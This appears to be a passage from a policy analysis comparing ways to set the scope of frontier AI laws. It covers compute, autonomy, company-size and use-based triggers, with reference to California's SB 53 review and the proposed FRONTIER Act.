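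How long a model can work on its own is a poor guide to the harm it can do. One of Epoch AI's tests let a model work for 19 days without human intervention, and the model only rebuilt a piece of software. A coding agent with access to a live system could delete that system with a single command. Autonomy seems more useful as something a covered company must assess, or as one factor in a regulator's decision, than as the threshold that determines which companies are covered.

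### The company instead of the model

A law could also apply to a company based on its size or its spending on AI, regardless of which models it trains. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models.

The main advantage of a company trigger is that a company's duties would not depend on the details of each training run. If a developer trained one model above the compute threshold and then a better one below it, the trigger would cover both. A developer also couldn't avoid the law just because all its models were below 10^26 operations. If lawmakers wrote the duties to include them, the trigger would also cover the company's new scaffolds, its agents and the way its staff use them.

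California's test also looks good on the state's own three questions. Companies know their revenue and can budget their spending, and the test is simple enough to state in a sentence. Outsiders can check the accounts of listed companies, though a private company's research budget is harder to see. Companies and regulators might also disagree about whether computing was bought for research or for serving customers.

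The July version of the FRONTIER Act would put companies in tiers. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the top tier would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, and would include every duty of the lower tiers. A company's tier matters only if it has trained a frontier model, so the bill keeps compute as the trigger.

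According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a proposed California ballot measure would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined as those that do substantial AI research in California and meet certain thresholds of scale.

A trigger based on company size would probably not cover the builder. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. At roughly that rate, the builder's fine-tuning would have cost about $1 million, a thousandth of the spending in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier. A test aimed at big companies leaves out a small firm with a dangerous agent, and a badly drawn revenue test could include a hotel chain that uses AI to answer emails. Counting only spending on AI development would easily exclude the hotel chain. Missing the small firm is unavoidable, though its agent may well run on a large company's model.

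California's government is also considering much broader rules. On 18 November the state released a report by its Government Operations Agency, written with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

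The announcement also calls these "baseline standards for all AI developers". The builder fine-tuned a model, so it would probably count as a developer. A company that only wrote a scaffold might not, so the choice between "AI companies" and "AI developers" could determine whether it has any duties. A standard for everyone would remove the need for a threshold, but it would reverse the legislature's 2025 decision to spare smaller companies.

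### Rules at the point of use

The remaining option is to regulate how agents are run, wherever the model came from. For example, a law could require anyone who offers an agent that runs commands unattended to check who their customers are, keep a log, and be able to stop the agent.

In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examined whether the technology for such rules exists. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms, such as watching a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari used evidence from four companies to rate each one on a four-point scale, from in use today to purely speculative.

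Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms build on technology already in commercial use. The top rating means only that some major provider runs that technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. The mechanisms work if the company running the model cooperates and the user has no more than moderate skill. None is adequate against a company or agency with a state's resources. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, but controls on the surrounding platform can survive it.

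A second person checked seven of the ratings, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one point on the other two. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample. The ratings come from large commercial providers, so they don't apply to someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

Ansari writes that the EU AI Act does not address inference. This is true of the Act's compute threshold, but under the Code of Practice, an increase in inference compute can be a reason to update a risk report. A law's duties can cover how people use a model even if the threshold that triggers them does not.

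The builder would know in advance that it was covered, because it decides what its agent can do. Whether outsiders could check would depend on where the agent ran. If the builder rented servers, the cloud company could keep records and identify its customers, as some researchers have proposed for large training runs. But inference would be harder to track than a training run, which is one large job for a known customer, because it involves a great many small requests, many sent by other software. Ansari adds that monitoring each request intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. If the builder used its own machines, there might be no record outside the company.

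A rule on use also has to specify which uses matter. The EU's high-risk rules do this by listing purposes, and the list usually doesn't cover a coding agent that can run for a week. A list of abilities, such as running commands on other people's computers, would cover that agent but also thousands of harmless programs. Ansari cites work by Williams and colleagues, who would start with voluntary guidance for downstream builders and duties for upstream companies, and only later regulate the builders directly. That seems sensible while nobody knows how many builders there are or which mechanisms work. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for identifying models worth watching.

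### California's first review

The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but it does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page shows that it took public comments until 1 June. In August, the state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gave the due date but no filing date. The Government Operations Agency's November report is a separate document.

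The main options compare as follows on the department's three questions:

| Trigger | Known in advance? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it reach the builder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Yes | Mostly | With company or data-centre records | No |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Yes | Fairly | With the same records | Its supplier, and possibly the builder |
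| Inference compute | No | No | Rarely | Yes, if customers use enough |
| Measured capability | Only after testing | No | Yes, with access to the model | Possibly, depending on the harness |
| Perplexity | Roughly | Yes, once there is an agreed text | Easily for open weights | Only through the model it uses |
| Length of autonomous operation | Yes | No | With the agent's logs | Yes, above the limit |
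| Company revenue and AI spending | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably not |
| Rules on use | Yes | Depends on the list of uses | For hosted agents | Yes |

The department may recommend changes only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It could suggest a lower threshold or a test based on spending. Duties for companies that only write scaffolds would be hard to fit under any of the three terms and would probably need a separate law.

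Lowering the compute threshold would be the easiest change. At 10^25 operations, California's threshold would match the EU's, and the open-weight model in the example would count as a frontier model. Smaller companies newly covered by the law would have relatively light duties, because SB 53 requires frameworks and risk assessments only from large frontier developers. But Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 operations, many of them considerably, without saying by how much, so it is unclear whether a threshold of 10^25 would cover them. Any new threshold could also become too high as algorithms improve. Adding a test based on AI spending would be more durable, because a frontier company is likely to spend heavily even if each training run becomes cheaper.

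Updating the number will be slow in either case, because each change needs another bill. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, but the legislature replaced that power with the department's yearly recommendations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a middle option, in which the legislature writes a broad definition and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update.
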